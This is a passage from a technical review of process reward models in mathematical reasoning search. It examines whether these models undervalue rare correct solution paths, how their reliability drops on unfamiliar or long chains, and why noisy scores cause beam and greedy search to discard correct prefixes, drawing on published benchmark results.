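The score in the theorem averages over a class of problems, but a real PRM takes the specific problem as input. It could learn that comparing numbers from left to right fails when there are sums to work out first, and give that step a low score only on those problems. The theorem therefore applies only to the extent that a PRM's scores don't reflect the features that make a problem exceptional.

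The assumption fails for many rare methods, even as a claim about averages. In the number-comparison example, the rare route of working out both sides is correct more often than the common one because it also succeeds on the simple questions. An accurate average would therefore be higher for the rare route, contrary to Proposition 4.2.

For two of the cases on Bu and colleagues' list of common methods that sometimes fail, a more general method exists. The quadratic formula solves every quadratic equation, including those such as *x*² + *x* + 1 = 0 that cannot be factorised with whole numbers. Pythagoras's theorem applies only to right-angled triangles, but the law of cosines works for any triangle. If a generator can carry out the general method but seldom chooses it, a PRM that scores by average success should not score the method lower for being rare. The argument that a PRM favours common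 paths is stronger for specialised tricks, such as a substitution that simplifies one problem in fifty and does not help with the others.

Common solution paths cause many mistakes. Bu and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun and colleagues (2025) of 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 language models, which found that many errors came from misapplying a familiar pattern, such as treating overlapping events as independent. Prompts that warned the models about likely errors raised accuracy on that type of problem by 6.1 percentage points. The problem text evidently often contains enough information for a model to avoid its default solution path, and a PRM reading the same text might use that information too.

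### When backing the usual route is a mistake

Suppose a common route solves 80% of the problems of some kind, a rare route solves the other 20%, and nothing in a problem shows which route it needs. Always taking the common route gives 80% accuracy. Taking the common route 80% of the time and the rare route 20% of the time gives only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A PRM that always scores the common route higher therefore leads to the highest accuracy available, even though the search fails on every problem that needs the rare route.

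Results on majority voting suggest that the most common answer is often correct. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The most frequent answer was correct in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7%, so a less frequent answer was correct in only 9.3%. A method that overrides the vote therefore has about eight chances to spoil a correct answer for each chance to rescue a wrong one. When the most frequent answer was wrong, however, the correct answer was still among the 16 in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). *The Majority is not always right* (2025) identifies outvoted correct answers as the typical failure of voting, which amplifies an error when the correct solutions are in the minority.

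These figures are for final answers, and a rare solution path often leads to the same answer as a common one. If an unusual proof and a standard calculation both give 12, dropping the proof doesn't change the result. Losing rare paths matters on problems where all the common paths fail.

Preferring the common route is a mistake when the system has information that the score does not reflect. In the example, always taking the common route solves 80% of the problems, but a system could solve all of them if a feature of each problem showed which route it needs. The preference is also a mistake when the system has several attempts and can check the answers, because trying each route once would solve every problem, while repeating the common route would still solve 80%.

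Pruning makes this worse, because the evidence against a common first step may turn up only several steps later.

### Consistency and familiarity

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models rely on the problem text. They compared the scores that three PRMs and one outcome model gave before and after deleting the problem, deleting part of the solution, changing the numbers in the problem, or swapping in the text of another problem. Deleting the problem generally changed the scores least, while deleting all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer changed them far more.

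Hiding the problem from the PRM also had little effect on selection when the generator was strong. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 16 solutions to each problem and let a PRM choose one. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 64.4% without selection and 67.4% with the larger PRM, or 67.2% when that PRM could not see the problem. With a smaller PRM, hiding the problem lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 66.1%.

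These results support the worry that a PRM scores a solution without checking whether the method suits the problem. But a written solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and conditions, so deleting the problem may remove little information. Deleting the problem also reduced accuracy more when the generator was weak. With eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model, selection by the outcome model raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, but only to 32.2% when the problem was missing. When the outcome model was given the wrong problem, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below the accuracy without selection. Changing the numbers in the problem also altered the scores considerably, especially on grade-school questions. The models clearly compare the solution with the problem when they are given both.

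Bu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that neural scorers favour common patterns. That goes beyond what Xu and colleagues measured, because they did not sort the correct solutions by how common they were. By consistency they mean that the parts of a solution fit together and match the question, which can be as true of an unusual proof as of a standard one. They did suggest, however, that reward models may generalise poorly beyond familiar solution structures.

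Another of their tests is more relevant to tree search, which has to choose among unfinished solutions. When the larger PRM was given only the first half of each solution, selecting by its scores gave 64.5% accuracy, about the same as no selection. If early steps carry so little usable information, a PRM may score them by how familiar they look, though it might also rank them at random.

Other researchers have proposed that familiarity itself raises scores. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) suggests that frequent templates, stock phrases and step length influence how the generator writes a step and also lead human or automated labellers to rate it higher. A PRM trained on those ratings would then learn to reward the template along with the logic. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper's causal diagram assumes the link between templates and ratings. Agrawal and colleagues similarly argue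 that PRMs learn to reward fluency and local plausibility. But a fluent solution can use an unusual method, so a preference for fluency would harm rare routes only if their steps also tend to be worded unusually.

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) reports the opposite tendency among wrong answers. Those with the highest scores were mostly rare, and frequent ones seldom scored highest. That would not happen if PRMs simply rewarded whatever is common.

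### Tests on unusual correct solutions

A direct test would compare the reward model's scores for two correct solutions to the same problem, one using a common method and one using a rare method. No published experiment appears to have done this.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It includes 165 error-free alternative solutions to problems from PRM800K. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote them, and the researchers filtered out incorrect or unreasonable ones. The 14 PRMs tested averaged 95.3 out of 100 on these solutions, close to the human score of 96.2. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which had trained on hard rollout labels, scored lowest at 86.1. So PRMs do not routinely reject a correct solution just because it differs from the reference.

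However, a PRM can do well on error-free solutions by accepting nearly every step. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scored 99.8 on the alternatives, but across the benchmark it recognised 95.0% of correct steps and only 13.0% of incorrect ones. Song and colleagues also did not select the alternatives for rarity, and a language model may well have written them using standard methods.

More importantly for search, the test measures whether each step passes a threshold, not how a rare correct step ranks against a common one.

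*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups errors by type of reasoning and finds that PRMs detect some types much better than others. One PRM, ReasonEval-7B, scored about 51 on errors made when restating a problem and between 69 and 78 on errors made when combining earlier conclusions. The difference may partly reflect position, because the restating errors began at step 1.5 on average and the combining errors at step 7.2, and Song and colleagues found that PRMs generally detect later errors better. All 2,995 solutions in the benchmark contain errors, so it can't show whether a PRM undervalues a correct solution of an unusual type.

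A proper experiment would measure how often the generator takes each route and compare the PRM's scores at the step where the routes separate. It would need routes that the generator chooses at very different rates but completes equally often once it starts them. Without this match, a lower score might not show a bias against rare methods, because a PRM trained to predict value should score a route lower if the generator seldom completes it. Pairing each rare correct step with a common wrong one would then show whether the preference is strong enough to make a search miss the correct answer.

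## How reliable the scores are on unfamiliar and long solutions

Several studies have found that PRM scores generally predict success less reliably when the problems, the generator or the length of the solutions differ from the PRM's training data. However, the scores can be too low as well as too high, and even a perfect PRM would show some of this loss of reliability.

### Tree search against best-of-8

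Cinquin and colleagues compared search methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to AIME, a difficult American school competition. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the consensus-filtered model from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The table gives each method's average accuracy and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it generated.

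| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 samples per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 samples per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text as best-of-8, and MCTS about 11 times as much, without raising average accuracy.

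Greedy best-first search did far worse than the rest. At each round it extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix in the tree, however short. Much of its failure came from not finishing, since it reached a final answer only 53% of the time. This is probably because short prefixes have few steps that could be wrong, so their scores stay high and the search keeps returning to them.

One benchmark makes the average for MCTS misleading. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so a technical fault seems more likely than poor search, though Cinquin and colleagues do not explain the result. Without MMLU-STEM, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%.

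MCTS also did well on the hardest problems, solving 7 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 8 of the 30 from 2024. Best-of-8 solved 4 and 5, and a perfect selector choosing among the same eight independent solutions would have solved 6 and 7. The margins are tiny and MCTS generated much more text, but tree search has the most to gain on problems like these, which the generator rarely solves.

Coverage over the eight solutions was 79.8%, about 7 points above best-of-8 accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator often produces a correct solution that the PRM fails to rank first. But part of the gap probably comes from guessing. Three multiple-choice benchmarks account for about a third of it, and eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time. On the other 20 benchmarks, the gap averages 5.5 points.

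Raising the number of samples per step from 6 to 20 did not help greedy search either. It more than tripled the amount of text generated and slightly lowered accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the best PRM score no longer justifies drawing another sample, and its better version reached only 71.4%. If the PRM ranked next steps correctly, a wider choice should have raised accuracy, unless the extra samples repeated the first few.

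The study covers one generator and one PRM from the same family, and its best-of-N comparison uses at most eight solutions. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from other PRMs with the same weaknesses.

### Scores early in a solution

To find out why tree search gained so little, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the PRM's score at each step and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This fits the relatively good results of their version of MCTS, which used only the scores of finished solutions.

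Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to the PRM, but even a perfect PRM would show one. Suppose half the prefixes late in the solutions have a value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Scores equal to those values have a correlation of 0.8 with the final outcome. If the values early on are 0.6 and 0.4, equally accurate scores have a correlation of only 0.2, because the outcome still depends heavily on what the generator does next. Better training can remove the PRM's own errors but not this uncertainty.

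Two other things make the decline hard to interpret. The average solution had 9.7 steps, so the figure for ten steps before the end comes only from longer solutions, which probably belong to harder problems. The PRM was also trained to recognise correct steps, and an opening step is often correct even if the solution later goes wrong. A PRM trained to estimate value might predict the outcome better from the same step.

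*PRM-BAS* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a PRM that scores solutions to problems with images. The PRM had higher training loss and more variable scores on early steps, so the proposed search keeps many prefixes at the start and fewer as the solution grows. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) build the pattern into their theory by assuming that scoring noise never increases from one step to the next.

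### Problems unlike the training data

The PRM's training problems came from GSM8K and MATH. In Cinquin and colleagues' results, the correlation between the last step's score and correctness averages 0.63 on these two benchmarks and 0.47 on the other 21. The correlation is higher on familiar problems only in about the last 30 steps of a solution. Before that, it is low for both groups.

The correlation is not always lower on unfamiliar benchmarks. It is 0.62 on AIME 2024 and 0.36 on MMLU-STEM, compared with 0.56 on GSM8K. But each figure pools solutions to many problems, so a PRM can achieve a high correlation by giving low scores to every solution of a hard problem. That does not help a search choose between two solutions to the same problem. On AIME 2024, best-of-8 was no more accurate than a majority vote, despite the high correlation.

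How reliable the scores are also depends on the subject. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested PRMs on questions from many fields, including law. A PRM trained on several fields gave higher accuracy than one trained only on mathematics, with both beam search and MCTS.

### PRMs paired with different generators

A PRM may also have to score solutions in an unfamiliar style, even when the problems are familiar. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) paired two PRMs, from *Math-Shepherd* and the Qwen family, with two generators, Llemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran beam search ten times for each pair on 50 MATH problems.

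Song, Ma and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the PRM's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. This method scores the same prefix several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. The scores should barely change if the training data included many similar prefixes, and vary more if the prefix is unfamiliar. They found much higher variance when a PRM scored text from a generator unlike those behind its training data, and they report that accuracy also fell. With only 50 problems and four pairs, the effect of unfamiliarity is hard to separate from the effect of each model's quality.

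Their larger experiment covers five generators and three PRMs on 500 MATH problems. They designed it to test their own search method, but it also includes ordinary beam search and best-of-N, with results averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 solutions. The table shows how many percentage points beam search gained or lost relative to best-of-N.

| Generator | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Qwen2.5-Math PRM | Skywork PRM |
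|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | +1.4 | +5.7 | +6.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −4.0 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −7.2 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −5.6 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −4.8 | −0.5 | −2.9 |

Beam search did worse than best-of-N for four of the five generators with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, but better for four of the five with each of the other PRMs. The general quality of the PRM seems to matter more than whether it shares a model family with the generator, because the Qwen PRM also helped both Llama generators.

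With the two better PRMs, beam search helped the two smallest generators most. It did not help the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with any PRM. Cinquin and colleagues used a similar combination, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator with the Qwen PRM, so their negative result may not apply to weaker generators.

Changing the generator can make the scores wrong in two ways. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the PRM's prediction error from a mismatch between the generator that produced the training labels and the one used in the search. In the earlier coin problem, a PRM that had perfectly learned the value of 0.1 for the generating function would still mislead a search whose generator was better at algebra. Monte Carlo dropout might not reveal this, because every version of the network may output 0.1.

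### Unfamiliar steps can score too high

In one beam search that Song, Ma and colleagues examined, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative, so the search ranked the wrong step higher. Under Monte Carlo dropout, the variance of the score was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one (standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.03). The 0.09 gap between the scores was only about half the wrong step's standard deviation.

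Song, Ma and colleagues describe the wrong step as unfamiliar to the PRM and the correct one as familiar. In this case the PRM gave a higher score to the unfamiliar step, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about common solution paths.

They also give an example in which unfamiliarity lowered the score. The problem asks for the smallest integer *x* for which (√*x* − 1)/(*x* − 2) is a real number. The generator worded a correct step unconventionally, and the PRM gave it a low score with a high variance. An ordinary search would probably have pruned the step, even though its method may have been standard.

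These are selected examples, so they do not show how often each kind of error occurs. Song, Ma and colleagues also inferred unfamiliarity from the variance of the scores, without comparing the steps directly with the training data. Still, their examples suggest that unfamiliarity can raise a PRM's score as well as lower it.

Both kinds of error can cause a search to lose a correct path, but they need different remedies. Raising the score of every unusual step would rescue some correct steps that the PRM underrates and also promote wrong steps that the PRM already overrates. A single score does not show how reliable it is, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, so a search that uses only the score cannot distinguish these two errors.

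Song, Ma and colleagues also show how such errors could accumulate over a long solution. Suppose an unfamiliar candidate appears with probability ε at each of *T* steps, the search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected accuracy then falls by at least *T*ερΔ. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, the minimum loss is 3 percentage points over 10 steps and 30 points over 100 steps. This calculation assumes the generator never corrects its mistakes, but reasoning models often do.

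### Why long chains of reasoning are difficult to score

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that few PRMs are designed for the long, self-correcting text of reasoning models, and that collecting rollout labels for such text takes a lot of computation. A PRM trained on short, direct solutions may score an abandoned attempt too low even when it was useful.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on two sets of long reasoning traces for 1,000 problems, one written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other by a Google model. The PRM gave the DeepSeek traces higher scores on average, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. The paper treats this overlap as a sign that the PRM is poor at telling better traces from worse ones. This evidence is weak, because many of the two models' traces may have been similar in quality.

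In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently outperform methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. They attribute this to step quality, which on average either rises to a peak and then declines or declines from the start. They then used changes in the PRM's scores to detect the peak and stop the search there. This did better than both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM, so the scores evidently contained some useful information.

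### A value model trained on long chains

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained clearer gains by training a new scorer on long chains. For each of about 45,000 problems, they collected 14 chains from DeepSeek models of four sizes and cut each chain at four random points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then wrote one completion from each cut. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished, and trained a value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict that label from every point in the completion. The method needs no step labels or definition of a step.

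The generator writes two 4,096-token blocks from each surviving prefix, and the search keeps the block with the higher value score. At the end, the system takes a weighted vote, adding up the value scores of the solutions that share an answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this search on 120 problems from four mathematics competitions, using the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a budget of 256 solutions. A simple majority vote was correct on 39.7% of the problems. The table compares four scorers, each used first only to weight the votes and then also to guide the search.

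| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Guided search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Outcome model trained on the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The two existing PRMs gained only 0.4 points from guiding the search, which agrees with the finding of Zhang, Gao and colleagues. The search method was the same for all four scorers, so the difference in gains must come mainly from the scorers. The existing PRMs are much larger, so size does not explain their smaller gain. The training data seem to matter most. Even the outcome model, which learned only to judge complete solutions, gained 1.7 points from search after training on long DeepSeek chains.

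Weighting the votes accounts for 3.5 points of the new value model's 6-point gain over a simple majority vote, and search accounts for the other 2.5. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues instead returned the single solution with the highest value, search gave no comparable benefit. A vote is less vulnerable to one wrong solution with an inflated score.

Block size may be another reason why the results differ. A DeepSeek response often contains hundreds of line breaks, so a search that treats each one as the end of a step must choose hundreds of times. A search with blocks of 4,096 tokens and a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response chooses at most four times. It bases each choice on far more text and has fewer chances to drop a good prefix. On AIME 2024, smaller blocks lowered accuracy. Choosing blocks at random also lowered it, so the value model's scores on unfinished chains were useful.

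Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. Up to half of the generator's ordinary responses reached the limit, often without an answer, and the value model had learned to predict unfinished responses. Guided solutions were 12% shorter on average. In the examples that Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined, the value model gave higher scores to direct deductions than to trial and error or wandering arguments. This preference saves computation, but it could lower the scores of an unusual approach that takes longer to produce results.

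Guided search's advantage over majority voting shrank as the generator grew. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, guided search reached 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With 14 billion parameters, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 guided search did worse, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning was becoming unfamiliar to the value model. However, the training data included opening sections by the 14-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model wrote every completion. The value model may therefore have given low scores to opening sections that the smallest model could not finish but the larger one could. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recommend training new value models for stronger generators, using completions from similarly capable models.

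## Why keeping only the highest scores loses correct paths

Random errors in a PRM's scores can make a search lose a rare correct step, even if the PRM has no preference for common routes. A search that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep a candidate whose error happened to be large and positive. If only one candidate is correct, the one kept is probably wrong. Theory from 2026 quantifies this risk. Experiments from 2025 show that searches do discard correct prefixes during selection, although simple random error probably explains only part of the loss.

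### One selection with noisy scores

Joo and Klabjan derive a lower bound on the chance that a greedy search picks a non-viable prefix. They treat each score as the sum of the prefix's true score, a bounded systematic error (the bias) and random noise. The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Suppose the search has sampled *v* viable and *w* non-viable prefixes. Let *g* be the largest lead, in units of σ, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the noise is added. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The derivation then runs as follows:

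1. Choose a cutoff that lies *a* standard deviations above the best noise-free score among the viable prefixes. (*a* can be negative.)
2. A viable prefix stays below the cutoff if its noise is less than *a* standard deviations. All *v* of them do so with probability at least Φ(*a*)^*v*.
3. A non-viable prefix exceeds the cutoff if its noise is more than *a* + *g* standard deviations. At least one of the *w* does so with probability at least 1 − Φ(*a* + *g*)^*w*.
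4. Because the noise is independent, both events happen together with probability at least Φ(*a*)^*v* × [1 − Φ(*a* + *g*)^*w*].
5. When both happen, a non-viable prefix has the highest score and the search picks it. This is true for every *a*, so we can use whichever *a* gives the largest bound.

If one viable prefix has a true score one standard deviation above that of three equal rivals, and there is no bias, the bound is largest near *a* = −0.28, where it equals 0.390 × 0.554. The search therefore picks a wrong prefix at least about 22% of the time. With 15 rivals, the bound is largest near *a* = 0.22, where it equals 0.587 × 0.830, so the search picks a wrong prefix at least about 49% of the time.

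The true risk is higher because the bound leaves out cases where the viable prefix and its best rival fall on the same side of the cutoff. Averaging over all noise values gives the exact risk.

| Candidates | Lower bound | Exact risk of a wrong pick | Risk if picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 viable, 3 non-viable | 22% | 45% | 75% |
| 1 viable, 15 non-viable | 49% | 74% | 94% |

The noisy scores are still much better than a random choice, but a search that keeps one prefix out of 16 will usually discard the only viable one.

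If three of the four candidates are viable, the same noise causes a wrong pick only about 7% of the time. Random error therefore harms rare routes more than common ones. A correct step that the generator often proposes appears several times among the candidates, so it has more chances of a high score than a rare step, which appears only once.

### Ten steps and a wider beam

In a greedy search, these risks accumulate from step to step. If each of ten steps carries a risk of at least 22%, the search stays on a viable prefix throughout with probability at most 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. With the exact risk of 45% per step, that probability is about 0.3%.

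This example assumes that exactly one candidate in four is viable at every step, which is true of few problems. If three in four were viable, the search would stay on a viable prefix for all ten steps about half the time. A wrong step that the generator can still correct does not count as a failure here, because the prefix remains viable.

Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores in a standard beam search on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised accuracy from 71% to 73%, a difference of two problems. Noise of 1.0 lowered it to about 62%, and noise of 3.0, which they call extreme, lowered it to about 59%. If only one candidate in four had usually been viable, such heavy noise would have ruined almost every solution. Most of these problems must have offered many viable prefixes, so the alarming figures given earlier apply to the minority that offer few.

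A wider beam is less likely to lose a viable prefix, because that happens only if enough rivals outscore it to fill the beam. If one of 16 prefixes is viable, keeping four loses it about 39% of the time, compared with 74% for keeping one.

That improvement depends on the PRM's errors being independent. Suppose the 15 rivals are all copies of one wrong step and the PRM gives them the same score. Then either all of them beat the viable prefix or none does, so the risk is 24% however many copies there are, and whether the search keeps one prefix or four. The errors on real candidates fall somewhere between independent and identical. Joo and Klabjan accept that similar prefixes probably share errors, and their selection method, maximin search, penalises keeping similar prefixes for that reason.

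Their benchmark results also show that a larger budget does not always lower accuracy. They ran PRM-guided beam search with two generators on four benchmarks, always keeping a quarter of the candidates. Accuracy was higher with 64 candidates than with 16 in all eight combinations of generator and benchmark. For example, on 500 MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, beam search accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, while best-of-N accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.8%.

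### When extra candidates do harm

The lower bound grows with the number of non-viable candidates if the number of viable ones stays fixed. But a search that samples more steps usually finds more of both. Joo and Klabjan conclude that a larger sample can help or harm, depending on whether the gain in viable candidates outweighs the added risk that a non-viable one scores high by chance.

In the simplest version of their model, however, a larger sample can only help. This version assumes that every viable prefix has the same lead and that every score has the same amount of independent normal noise. A higher score then always means a higher chance that the prefix is viable, and the top score tends to rise with sample size. The top pick is viable 55% of the time when one of four candidates is viable, and 67% of the time when four of 16 are.

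So this kind of noise explains why a search discards correct prefixes that it has already sampled, but it cannot explain why accuracy would fall as the search samples more. There are several ways that could happen:

- The viable candidates may be copies of one step while the wrong ones all differ. A PRM gives copies the same score, so extra samples bring new wrong steps with new chances of a lucky score, but no new chance for the correct step.
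- The scores of wrong steps may vary more than those of correct steps. The highest scores in a large sample then come mostly from wrong steps, even if correct steps score higher on average. In the calculation error that Song, Ma and colleagues examined, the wrong step's score did have a much higher variance.
- The PRM may consistently overrate a type of wrong step that is rare enough to appear only in large samples.

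Only the last of these is a systematic bias, and it is toward something unusual. A search that gets worse with more candidates is therefore not evidence that its PRM gives common routes higher scores.

### Overestimation and the useful width of a beam

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by estimating how much noise inflates the highest score among the wrong candidates. If one of *n* candidates is correct and the scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, that score exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)), which the paper calls the overestimation bias. For 16 candidates the formula gives 2.3σ, although the exact average is closer to 1.7σ.

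Setting the bias equal to the correct candidate's lead, Δ, gives their estimate of the largest useful number of candidates, 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)). This is fewer than three when the lead is one standard deviation (σ), about eight when it is two and about 91 when it is three. A slightly better scorer should therefore allow a much wider search.

The formula gives the point at which the best wrong candidate scores about as high, on average, as the correct one, which is not the point at which search becomes worse than no search. With a lead of one standard deviation, 16 candidates are far beyond this limit, yet the top pick is correct 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as conservative and note that search may still help beyond it.

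The experiment tested beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with beam widths from 1 to 4. At width *k* the search generated *k*² candidates at each step, so at width 1 it wrote one solution without selecting. The two scorers were the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and perplexity, which measures how confident the generator is in its own text. The table gives accuracy at the narrowest and widest settings.

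| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the PRM, all three generators did best at the widest setting, so the experiment never reached a width at which PRM-guided search began to decline. Dalal and colleagues see the contrast between the scorers as confirmation of their formula. However, they did not measure Δ or σ, and they inferred from accuracy that perplexity was the noisier scorer. The same pattern would also follow from any theory in which better scores allow wider search.

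A very small difference in score can lead the search to choose a wrong path over a correct one. On one biology question with 12 candidates, it chose a path with the wrong answer that scored −3.0405 over a path with the correct answer that scored −3.0496, a difference of 0.009. Across 2,770 selections in biology, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart 44.3% of the time.

The scorer in this case was perplexity, so the case is not direct evidence about PRMs. Both paths had also already stated an answer, and a beam of width 4 would normally have kept both at an intermediate step, so this may have been a choice between finished solutions. A narrow margin also does no harm when both candidates are correct.

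### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides a clearer test of whether selection loses correct paths. It compares the coverage of beam search with that of repeated sampling, which generates each solution independently and without a scorer.

The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on the training problems of GSM8K or MATH. Yu and colleagues trained two scorers from each generator, a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data and an outcome-supervised value model on 50 solutions per GSM8K problem or 100 per MATH problem. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

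The compared methods had the same "sample size", meaning they produced the same number of complete solutions, but they used different amounts of computation. The search generated eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept, so a search with a sample size of 32 considered 256 candidates in each round and generated roughly eight times as much text as 32 independent attempts. The comparison therefore favours the search at every sample size.

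On GSM8K, PRM-guided search with a sample size of 1 had over 20 points more coverage than a single attempt. It had fallen behind repeated sampling by a sample size of 16 and was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, it ended nearly 30 points behind, while value-guided search was behind from a sample size of 4 onward and ended about 20 points behind.

The next table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. It shows how many percentage points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling.

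| Scorer and sample size | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Selection helps at every difficulty level with a single finished solution but hurts at every level with 32, most of all on the harder problems, where correct routes are scarcer. We would expect this if selection tends to drop correct prefixes when few are available.

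Beam search is likely to lose some coverage even with a fairly good scorer, because the solutions left at the end share ancestors.

Yu and colleagues also tested less familiar problems by leaving all level 4 or all level 5 problems out of training. At a sample size of 32, the value-guided search's deficit grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5. The PRM's deficits grew by only 1 to 2 points from around 40, so unfamiliarity was not its main problem.

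### Where the searches lost the correct path

Yu and colleagues investigated failures in value-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any rollout reached the correct answer. They then checked whether each failed search had lacked viable candidates at some step or had discarded them all.

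| Problems | Generator | No viable candidate | Viable candidates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Level 4, left out of training | DeepSeekMath | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Level 5, left out of training | DeepSeekMath | 18.8% | 81.2% |

Selection thus accounts for 77% to 89% of the failures. These shares are probably too high, because a rollout can reach the right answer by luck. On MATH, each step has 64 candidates with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts in total. If each rollout had a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the answer by luck, at least one candidate would count as viable 87% of the time, even if none of them contained a sound approach. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for PRM-guided search, though they expected a similar result.

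They also found that selection failed more often at steps where few candidates were viable. This fits the noise calculation, but it would happen with any imperfect scorer. Choosing 8 of 64 candidates at random would miss every viable candidate two-thirds of the time if three were viable, and almost never if 32 were.

Two other results are harder to explain by simple noise. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates but still kept only eight, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. In a separate test, they sampled up to 256 first steps and checked whether the scorer kept at least one viable step. As the sample grew, viable steps appeared on more problems, but the scorer's success rate barely rose, levelled off or declined.

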